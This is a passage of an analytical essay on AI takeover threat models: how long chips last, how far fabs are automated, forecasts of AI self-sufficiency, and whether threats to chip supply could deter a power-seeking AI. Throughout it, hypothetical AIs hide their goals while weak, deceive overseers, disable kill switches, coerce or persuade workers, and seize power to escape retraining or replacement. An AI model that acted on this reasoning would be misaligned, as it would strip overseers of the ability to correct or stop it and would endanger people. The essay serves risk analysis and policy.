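The calculation leaves out repair, which would make the stock last longer. Technicians could combine working parts from broken servers, and the AI could leave some chips switched off as spares or run others more slowly to keep them cool.

Without technicians, losses could be much faster. A typical H100 server holds eight processors. If one failure took the whole server out of use and nobody repaired it, half the servers would be gone in about 11 months rather than 7 years. Software can often isolate the bad processor and keep using the other seven, so the actual time would probably be between the two. Many of Nvidia's newer systems link 72 processors in one liquid-cooled rack, where a leak or a failed pump could stop all of them.

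A data centre also needs network switches, cables, power supplies and cooling equipment. At a new, fully staffed site, Meta recorded 35 interruptions from network switches and cables and only three from power supplies. Over several years, though, filters clog, pumps wear out and backup batteries decay, and staff normally replace them before they cause trouble.

If everyone disappeared, many data centres would probably lose power within days or weeks, long before their chips wore out. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. People run the power stations, keep gas moving through pipelines and repair power lines after storms. Sites with their own solar panels and batteries might last longer. The chip-failure calculation is more relevant to an AI that governed living people, because it could keep the electricians at work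 even if the fabs had stopped.

### What people still do in a fab

A modern chip plant already moves wafers with hardly any human help. Small vehicles on ceiling rails carry them between machines in sealed boxes, and software routes each box. Each machine loads the wafers, follows the settings for that step and reports its measurements. Most engineers watch the process on screens outside the clean room.

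People still do most of the maintenance on chipmaking machines. In an etching machine, for example, residue builds up and the plasma wears away the inner parts. A technician has to open the chamber, clean it, replace the worn parts and reseal it so that it holds a vacuum. The machine then processes test wafers before it returns to production. A badly seated part can ruin wafers without any obvious sign of a fault.

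Toolmakers have begun to automate some of this work. In December 2024 Lam Research introduced Dextro, a robotic arm on a mobile base that replaces parts, tightens bolts and cleans surfaces in some of its etching machines. Lam says it positions parts more accurately than people can by hand. But a technician has to bring it to the machine and operate it, and it does only a few known jobs on a few models. Samsung reportedly hopes to run its fabs without people by 2030, though a company's target is weak evidence of what will happen.

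Installing machines is further from being automated. ASML's newest EUV machine arrives in about 250 crates, and about 250 people spend six months assembling it. An AI that only wanted to maintain its current output could avoid most of this work for some years, but an AI that wanted to increase output would need machines installed continually and construction crews for each new fab.

AI may take over fault-finding sooner, since much of it is comparing measurements from hundreds of machines, but someone might still have to open a machine to check the AI's diagnosis. Supply work is spread across more places than any of the other jobs. Even a fab without workers would need people elsewhere to make its gases and chemicals, mine the raw materials, load the ships and drive the trucks.

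No one has published what proportion of this work machines already do, but staffing plans give a rough idea. TSMC expects its first three fabs in Arizona to employ about 6,000 people, even though these fabs are among the newest in the world. That number doesn't include the toolmakers' employees or anyone further up the supply chain.

### Hands, brains and repair bills

A fab might use a robot like Dextro, built for one machine, or a general-purpose robot that could do whatever a technician does. Most companies trying to make general-purpose robots are building humanoids, since the machines and aisles were designed for human hands and bodies. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025.

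Few of these robots do demanding work. In one of the better-documented trials, robots from the American company Figure loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over 11 months at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Figure reported that the forearm, which is crowded with joints and wiring, failed most often. Loading the same kinds of metal sheet in the same place is also far easier than finding a worn seal inside a vacuum chamber.

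Humanoid robots are still of limited use, and forecasts of their progress depend on why. Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagreed about the reason in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate published by the magazine Asterisk. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, leans towards thinking that the main limitation is the robots' AI. If she is right, better AI could make robots with today's bodies much more useful. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, thinks the bodies are also a long way from good enough, especially the hands. Picking up a delicate object takes just the right force, and a human fingertip has far better sensors for judging that force than any robot has.

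Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has argued that researchers have no good way to record what a human hand feels, so they have no data for teaching robots touch. Others answer that robots could use different sensors, just as self-driving cars use lasers and radar as well as cameras.

Lee also worries about the cost of repairs. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two and need repairs after a few days. If factories made 10 million robots a year and each lasted a week, only about 190,000 would be working at any time, compared with 50 million if each lasted five years. Lee accepts that the cost of making robots may fall predictably as production doubles, but doubts that anyone can forecast when robots will become reliable enough.

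Replacing a server or cleaning a fibre-optic connector is easier to automate than working inside an etching machine, since data centres contain thousands of nearly identical parts in neat rows. Microsoft researchers have proposed robots for repairing data-centre networks. An AI might therefore be able to maintain the chips it already has without human workers years before it could run a chip plant without them.

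### Forecasts of a self-sufficient AI

In 2023 the debate was mostly about whether a chip shortage would delay powerful AI. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, estimated a 0.4% chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions, including a 60% chance that companies would develop cheap, capable robots and a 70% chance that war would not derail AI development. Their main example of such a war was a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, because they expected the sanctions that followed to shut down most of the world's AI chip production.

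The danger of war contributed little to their pessimism. If they had been certain of peace, their answer would have risen only from 0.4% to 0.6%. The installed stock has also grown a great deal since then. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* lists sales of only about 400,000 H100-equivalents between the start of 2022 and March 2023. The table leaves out older chips and some makers, but the total at the end of 2025 was about 50 times as large. A halt today would still stop growth, but it would leave far more computing power running than it would have then.

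More recently, forecasters have considered when AI could do without people altogether. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a group of AI systems, with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself if every human suddenly died. To avoid shutting down, the AIs would have to maintain and replace everything they ran on. To multiply, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers and then chips, build data centres and power plants for the chips, and find new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran short.

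Cotra thinks this might be possible within five years and is more likely than not within ten, though she accepts that today's AI systems are far from able to do it. She makes this forecast because she expects AI to become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks, and companies to automate chipmaking as fast as they can since they can't get enough chips. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay adoption by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough.

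In their debate, Lee gave less than a 10% chance that it would happen within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it never would. He compared robots to the small delivery vehicles he had seen on an American campus six years earlier, which worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company that makes them has grown, but most people still never see one. He also said that Waymo's self-driving cars could handle about 99% of situations ten years ago, but the company will still need years to replace most taxis.

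Lee also asked how long it would take to restart the world's fabs if everyone in the chip industry vanished and only the machines and textbooks remained. He thought it might take decades, because so much of what fab workers know isn't written down. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on this work because it was profitable, and that a capable enough AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error.

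Cotra's first answer is more convincing for a fab than for its suppliers. TSMC and its customers would gain a lot from automating a job that holds up chip production, but a small company that makes one seal or chemical might gain very little. She expects general-purpose robots to cover such jobs, so this part of her forecast depends on robots that don't yet exist. Lee's comparisons show how slowly such machines have spread so far, but neither company had nearly as much money as is now going into AI chips. Lee also admitted he didn't know the chip industry well.

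In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages of industrial growth driven by AI. They expect AI to begin by telling each human worker what to do and how, and argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the middle stage, robots would replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with current physical technology and AI doing all the thinking, robots and their factories could double in number about once a year. In the final stage, very small machines might copy themselves within days or weeks.

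Doubling every year would be extremely fast for an economy, but it might still be too slow for an AI that started with few robots. An AI with 10,000 useful robots would need about ten years to reach 10 million. On Davidson and Hadshar's timetable, it would therefore have good reason to keep human workers for much of that decade. Their estimates also depend on the supply of every important material and part growing at the same pace, which is doubtful in the early years because only one company sells EUV machines.

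Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, don't expect this dependence to protect people. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) tells a story in which an AI uses money and deception to get people to work for it, then secretly causes a pandemic. The survivors are short of workers, so they build robots and hand over more of the economy to AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI eventually to invent technology that makes both people and ordinary factories unnecessary. They point out that living cells already build copies of themselves from common materials.

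Cells prove that such machines are physically possible, but not that an AI could quickly design its own. Experiments take time even for a brilliant scientist. Cotra thinks this route might come before a fully robotic chip industry. Lee replied that enough intelligent AI would probably find something that works, but that it could take decades.

### Extinction and takeover need different things

A 2025 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined how an AI might try to kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the planet. According to The Sociable, RAND thought that in any of these cases the AI would need the ability to survive without human maintainers, as well as the aim of causing extinction, access to important physical systems, and the ability to persuade or deceive people.

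RAND's report was sceptical that an AI could meet all of these conditions. Michael Vermeer, its lead author, wrote in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seemed to him more tangible dangers than AI.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Dutch campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI would have no reason to hurry. Once people had lost control, they would probably not regain it, so the AI could use them to carry out its plans for as long as it liked. This is a good answer if people keep working, but a much weaker one if they stop, because the AI would then have only as long as its electricity and chips lasted.

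The third of RAND's conditions also applies only to extinction. An AI that killed everyone who maintained it would soon destroy itself, but one that ruled people could keep them working in the fabs and power stations. Cotra accepts that an AI might take and keep firm control of the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks. Lee believes that AI could run a society of willing workers, who would wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, at least a decade before robots could replace them. He hopes that people would refuse to live like that.

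Estimates of how many workers this would take are largely guesswork. Cotra thinks tens of millions of people are necessary to sustain today's AI systems, and she would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track the number as it falls. She asked Lee whether a thousand unskilled people might be enough once robots did the rest. He thought it would take far more, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. For example, a mine in Chile that needed a person for only 1% of its work would still need someone there.

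Suppose 30 million people now do this work. Automating 99% of it would still leave 300,000 workers. Automating 99.99% would leave 3,000, and Cotra warns that an AI might find that many by coercing a small group or recruiting people willing to help it.

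## Could people deter an AI by threatening its chip supply?

An AI that still needed 3,000 workers would have to consider what would happen if they refused to work. If people could credibly threaten to close the chip plants, or to withhold what they need to run, an AI that wanted more chips might decide not to seize power, or might treat people better if it had already seized it.

All of this assumes an AI that wants power, and nobody knows how likely that is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, in which she found it hard to be extremely confident either that such an AI poses a large risk to human existence or that it poses none.

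### Can anyone threaten an AI?

The closest published argument is in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi. He imagines an AI that doesn't care about people but wants something they own, which it can buy or steal. If it steals, people can do nothing or punish it, for example by capping its electricity or computing power. The AI would most like to steal without being punished, but it would rather buy than be punished for stealing. People will punish it only if they would lose less by doing so than from the theft. In that case, the AI expects to be punished for stealing, so it buys instead. Thompson writes that the same reasoning applies to an AI that wants chips or political power.

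Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish. People can still refuse to produce goods, and the AI cannot steal goods that do not exist. If people make only enough for themselves, the AI may do better by paying them in advance to make more. Suppose the goods would be worth 100 to it on delivery, and it could get 70 by leaving people alone and doing something else. It will pay as long as it values later goods at least 70% as much as goods it has now. Thompson does not discuss fabs, but they fit this model well, since a chip takes months to make and next year's chips do not exist yet.

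Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, are much more pessimistic in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They argue that deterrence needs an opponent who notices threats, weighs consequences and changes its behavior in response, and that a powerful AI outside human control is unlikely to have the same incentives. Once it could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy, sanctions and even military force might no longer affect it.

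Thompson replies that losing resources makes any goal harder to reach, so even an AI with strange aims has a reason to avoid punishments that would take many of its resources. He also accepts that people would have to bribe an AI that needed nothing from them. The two sides are closer than they look, because both think people lose most of their power over an AI once it can supply itself.

### The argument in seven premises

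Threatening the fabs could restrain an AI only if all of the following were true:

1. The AI needs new chips from the existing plants.
2. People notice that it is taking over while they can still respond.
3. They still have physical access to the plants or to the plants' suppliers.
4. Enough of them act.
5. They accept losing chips that they need too.
6. The AI believes that they will do it.
7. It cannot simply wait until it no longer needs the plants.

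This list is a reconstruction, not any one author's argument. Thompson, writing about goods in general, argues for the premises about the AI's need, people's willingness to accept the loss, and the AI's belief. Other writers have discussed detection and waiting, but haven't applied them to fabs. The premises about access and numbers, and all the invented figures below, are inferences from the Taiwan debate.

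If the argument's seven premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all seven were true would be 21% (0.8 to the power of 7). That is probably too low, because the premises tend to hold or fail together. An AI that was bad at hiding would probably also be bad at persuading people and at guarding a fab. But the threat would then be most reliable against an AI that was unlikely to take over anyway.

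### What the AI would lose

If the chip plants closed, an AI would still have the chips already in data centres, and most of those chips would last for years. An AI that wanted only to keep running might hardly care about the threat at first. The threat would matter more to an AI that wanted more resources, and many researchers expect a capable AI to want them because they help with almost any goal.

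Whether the threat would deter an AI depends heavily on the AI's motives, which can be illustrated with the model of Beijing's decision. V now stands for what power is worth to the AI apart from chips, and S for the value of the chip industry it would control. The example for Beijing put V at 80 and S at 10, because China's leaders want Taiwan mainly for reasons other than chips. An AI may have no similar symbolic goal. If it wanted power mostly to get more computing, V might be 20 and S 70. With the other numbers unchanged, the AI would hold back if it thought there was more than a 14% chance that the threat would be carried out (8 ÷ 57), compared with 53% for Beijing.

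However, an AI could have a more urgent reason to act than Beijing does. If it expected its developers to retrain or replace it soon, its loss from not seizing power, R, might be 60 instead of 5. It would then seize power even if it were certain to lose the plants, because its payoff would be −54, compared with −60 if it did nothing.

### Would people notice in time?

An invasion fleet is easy to see, but an AI takeover might not have an obvious beginning. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one path in which people gradually hand decisions to automated systems until they can't manage without them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) suggests that a superintelligent AI's top priority might be to hide its presence so that nobody tries to switch it off.

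An AI could also work through a government or a company. Real officials would sign its chip orders, and TSMC would see an ordinary customer paying its bills. Anyone who stopped production would be breaking a contract or the law, and might have trouble convincing colleagues that an AI was behind the order.

Generous and colleagues cite research showing that large AI models can already deceive the people who oversee them and hide their real objectives. This is weak evidence that an AI could hide a takeover, since it would have to hide far more from far more people. But an AI trying to seize power might be much better at hiding than today's models.

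A short delay in noticing would matter less for a threat to the chip supply than for most other responses. If people noticed a week late, the AI would gain only another week's production of chips. But the threat would no longer work if people found out after the AI had secured the plants or stopped needing them.

One advantage of threatening the chip supply is that people would not have to find the AI itself. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) warn in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that tracking down an AI that had spread across personal computers could be effectively impossible. Leading-edge chip plants are easy to find because they are enormous buildings at known addresses.

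### Would enough people act?

Chinese troops could shut Taiwan's engineers out of the plants on the first day of an occupation. An AI that depended on technicians would have to keep letting them in, so they could disable a plant from inside or stop it by staying at home. But an AI that controlled the police could watch the technicians and threaten their families, as human occupiers have done.

People have defeated a seizure of power in this way before. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, took over Berlin with the help of mutinous troops, and the elected government fled. The government's Social Democratic ministers and the trade unions called a general strike, and about 12 million people joined. Many civil servants refused to take Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not give him money. He gave up after less than five days.

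Kapp's opponents had some advantages that people might lack against an AI. Everyone in Berlin knew that he had seized power, and the strikers had unions and an elected government to rally behind. Kapp also had nobody to replace the strikers. He needed trains and electricity that week, whereas an AI with plenty of chips could wait out a strike at the chip plants for years.

An AI also might not need every worker to return. Suppose a fab normally employs 1,000 specialists but could make a third of its usual output with 300. Even if 700 refused to work, the AI could keep getting chips. Each refusal would make the remaining specialists more valuable, so the AI could offer them enormous salaries. Thompson's model leaves this problem out because it treats humanity as one player.

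The supply chain gives people some protection against strikebreakers who would keep supplying an AI, because the Netherlands, Germany and Japan each control an input that leading-edge fabs cannot replace. One lasting refusal by any of them would eventually stop the most advanced production. If each country had an independent 30% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would refuse is 66% (1 − 0.7³). But the three decisions would not be independent if the same AI advised all three governments, or if all three feared the same retaliation.

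An AI might also talk people out of refusing. Generous and colleagues cite a controversial study by a Swiss group in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15% of the time, far more often than people do. This is worrying because an AI that controlled a large part of the world's computing could talk to every fab worker at once.

Still, changing an opinion is a much smaller step than helping an AI to rule one's country. The researchers also used the AI secretly, whereas fab workers might know that an AI was trying to persuade them, and they would have to answer to striking colleagues. The study suggests that AI can be unusually persuasive, but not that it could keep a workforce on its side during a takeover. One emergency measure that Barnett and colleagues say governments could prepare is a publicity campaign urging people not to cooperate with rogue AIs, but it is unclear how well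 this would work against a more persuasive opponent.

### What it would cost people

For a punishment to be believable, Thompson says, people must lose less by imposing it than by putting up with the AI. Switching the AI off might not meet this condition. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, shutting down an AI that ran power grids, communications and the financial system could be ruinous for everyone else.

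Closing chip plants would do much less harm. Phones, cars and hospitals would keep the chips they had, and the AI could keep running the power grid. People could also close only the leading-edge plants and leave the older ones open. The economic estimates for a war over Taiwan are too high for this case because they include the loss of ordinary chips for cars and appliances.

Even so, people might decide that carrying out the threat was not worth the loss. An AI could govern tolerably well for years, raise incomes and keep each new demand too small to justify a crisis, much as China could tighten a quarantine of Taiwan step by step. Many people would have to risk their comfortable lives over something they only suspected the AI might do later. By Thompson's logic, people would never punish an AI that did them less harm than the punishment itself would.

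### Would the AI believe it?

People would face the same commitment problem as Taiwan, since closing the plants after a takeover could not undo the takeover. But they would have a better reason to carry out the threat. Disabling the plants could not free Taiwan from an occupier, whereas an AI without new chips would grow more slowly and might eventually need to bargain.

An AI might also be unusually good at telling whether people meant their threats. It could read their messages, study how they had behaved in earlier crises and ask millions of them what they would do. A bluff would probably fail, but the AI would also be unlikely to mistake a sincere threat for a bluff.

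An automatic mechanism for disabling chip plants would be hard to use against an AI, because it would have to be public to deter, and the AI would then know what to disable. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* reports that experts expect a superintelligent AI to make disabling its own kill switch one of its first subgoals. A refusal by scattered suppliers is a better threat than explosives or a remote shutoff run by software, because it has no single switch for the AI to disable.

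Believing a threat does not necessarily make an AI more cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), researchers set AI models against each other in simulated nuclear crises. When Anthropic's model Claude played against itself, the two sides believed each other's threats more than in any other pairing. Yet they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and one side had won by the seventh. The researchers concluded that credible threats had encouraged both sides to attack. The models were playing national leaders in a game, so this is weak evidence of how an AI would respond to a threat to its own chips.

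### Could it wait?

Threatening the chip plants would no longer deter an AI once it could run the whole supply chain with robots. Forecasts of when that will be possible range from about five years from now to never. An AI that understood this might behave well until then, in which case the threat would delay a takeover but not prevent it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that it would be rational for an AI that strongly wanted to preserve itself to hide its goals and pretend to share people's goals while it was weaker than them, and to end its dependence on them if it could. Deals between people tend to last when neither side can be sure of winning a fight, but a sufficiently intelligent AI might be sure of winning.

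Thompson is more hopeful about patience. An AI with no rivals could take everything people produce, but they would then have little reason to produce much next year. It could instead take a part of their output each year, which he compares to a tax. It will prefer to tax them if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

S now means what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything, s is what it gets in each later year, and T is the yearly tax it could collect instead. δ is how much the AI values a gain next year compared with the same gain now. If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, the AI will tax people rather than take everything as long as δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects an AI to meet that condition easily, because software has no natural lifespan and most of its existence would lie in the future. He adds that training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers have proposed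 as a safety measure, could backfire.

But in his model, people are always worth taxing. Suppose instead that the AI will need them for only k more years and values every year equally. Taxing them brings it 40 × k in total, while taking everything brings it 100 + 10 × (k − 1). With four years left, taxing brings more, 160 compared with 130. With two years left, taking everything does, 110 compared with 80. On these invented numbers, a patient AI would stop sparing people once it needed them for less than three more years.

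Waiting is risky for the AI too, because its developers might discover its aims or replace it, or another AI might get ahead of it. According to Thompson, rival AIs could also help people by giving them somewhere else to go. If people can leave for the territory of a less greedy AI, each AI has a reason to take less. A chip plant cannot move, but its engineers can leave, and the next shipment of Dutch chipmaking machines can go elsewhere. That protection would disappear if the rivals agreed not to compete for people.

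A ten-year delay would still be very valuable if people used it to learn how to detect hidden aims or build AIs without them. But if they used the time to automate the fabs, they would give up their leverage over the AI.

### How the two cases compare

| | Taiwan and China | People and an AI in power |
|---|---|---|
| Who threatens | Taiwan's government, perhaps with ASML, the Netherlands or the United States | Fab workers, suppliers and any government the AI does not control, with nobody to speak for all of them |
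| What the target wants | The island, mainly for political and historical reasons | Unknown: perhaps more computing power, perhaps only to avoid being replaced |
| What triggers action | A confirmed invasion | No agreed event, and perhaps no visible one |
| Who can veto | Taiwan's president, and the engineers who would have to do the work | No single group of people if one essential supplier is enough, but the AI could block action wherever it controlled the government |
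| How long the dependence lasts | Until China can make EUV machines or do without them, probably 2030 or later | Until robots can replace the workers, which may take from about five years to many decades |

China would also lose much less than an AI would if everyone else stopped work. China has more than a billion people, its own power stations and its own older fabs. An AI with few robots would need people to do physical work, generate its electricity and make its chips.

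People could threaten actions that would affect an AI faster than closing the fabs. Cutting the electricity to data centres would stop an AI at once wherever it had no other power supply. But this would do more harm to people who relied on those data centres, and whoever made the threat might not know which ones to cut off. Closing the fabs would take longer to affect the AI, but people could threaten that first and still threaten to cut the electricity later.

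### Threats between governments

Governments might use such threats against each other before any AI had power. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scheme of threatened sabotage, called mutual assured AI malfunction, that would start with spying. States could then use insiders to secretly tamper with a rival's AI, its training data or the plants that make its chips. If that failed, they might use malware to attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI.

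Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position, because a large AI project is hard to protect. Burying a data centre deep underground could make construction take three to five times as long, and insiders could still sabotage it. They want governments to agree in advance on what each step of escalation means, so that a small attack doesn't start a war. They also want data centres to be built far from cities and opened to inspection by rivals.

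*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the scheme works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that the standoff is likely to be temporary because chips and software keep improving. A country that could not do enough damage by hacking might turn to more dangerous threats, including nuclear ones. The paper also argues that slowing AI down would be useful because it would give researchers more time to make AI safe.

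Timing is another difficulty. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a treaty whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that this proposal assumes governments can recognise dangerous progress and stop it before anyone builds an AI smarter than people. Mutual assured AI malfunction relies on the same assumption.

This threat differs from one against an AI in power mainly because it has to convince a government rather than an AI. Beijing and Washington have known leaders, diplomats and long experience of each other, and each could hurt the other afterwards. Their threats would also come while people still made all the decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues say the scheme requires keeping dangerous AI in the hands of rational actors, meaning responsible states rather than extremists, whereas Thompson's argument requires the AI itself to be rational.

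Nuclear deterrence works partly because a country that has suffered a first strike can still retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a threshold, the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the loss the attacker suffers either way. Suppose D is 100 and I is 10. For an attack to be worthwhile, the prize must be worth at least 120 if π is 50%, and at least 1,000 if π is 10%. The paper argues that the threat of retaliation offers no such protection in a race to build human-level AI, because the winner would dominate so completely that the loser could not retaliate.

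Closing the fabs could be a slow way to retaliate against an AI that had already taken over, but it would work only while the AI still needed them. Neither the paper nor Hendrycks and colleagues make this argument. If governments couldn't retaliate after a takeover, they would have to act before one.

The United States has no public policy of this kind. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the government commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another country steals or sabotages American AI systems. Most of the details would be classified, and the public statement would be short and deliberately vague. This is similar to Washington's long-standing ambiguity over Taiwan, and it fits poorly with Hendrycks and colleagues' wish for every step to be clear to both sides.

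### Stopping the fabs by agreement

People would have much more control over the chip supply if governments had already set up ways to monitor the plants and shut them down. Researchers at MIRI have drafted the most detailed plans for this. Their aim is to prevent dangerous AI from being built, and they do not propose using the plans to threaten an AI that already exists.

Barnett and colleagues rate how ready the necessary technology is. They give their highest rating to shutting down fabs in a way that other countries can verify, because satellites and electricity readings would show whether a plant was running. Inspecting a working fab to make sure it makes only permitted chips is harder, and they rate it medium. They give their lowest rating to building controls into new chips and checking that the controls are there.

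On this basis they propose a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Rival countries would only need to check that certain factories had stopped, which is far easier than finding out what millions of chips are computing. They write that one country could impose the moratorium by itself as a last resort, but they do not explain how. They expect the moratorium to delay dangerous AI by decades if it starts early enough. It becomes less effective each year it is postponed, since the world has many more AI chips now than when they wrote in 2025.

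*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting chip production continue under supervision. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the plant to a registered data centre, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s anywhere else. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Governments could also cap yearly production at roughly the number needed to replace old chips and allow modest growth, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

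Such a cap would also make an AI more dependent on the fabs. With no stockpile and little growth, the existing chips would be older on average, so an interruption in supply would harm the AI sooner. The draft also allows for chips that officials could switch off remotely. This would let them disable chips already in data centres, which closing the fabs would not do, but an AI skilled at hacking would have a strong reason to find the switch before officials used it.

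Taiwan's place in the agreement would be awkward because China does not recognise it as a country. Scher and colleagues suggest following the approach Taiwan takes to nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States.

The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge, and either could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government is worried enough to sign. If they did sign, an AI with enough influence over one of them could block a decision to switch off chips. It would have more trouble keeping a chip plant running once inspectors could no longer monitor it, because the draft requires such a plant to stop without a vote, and the other government could veto its reopening.
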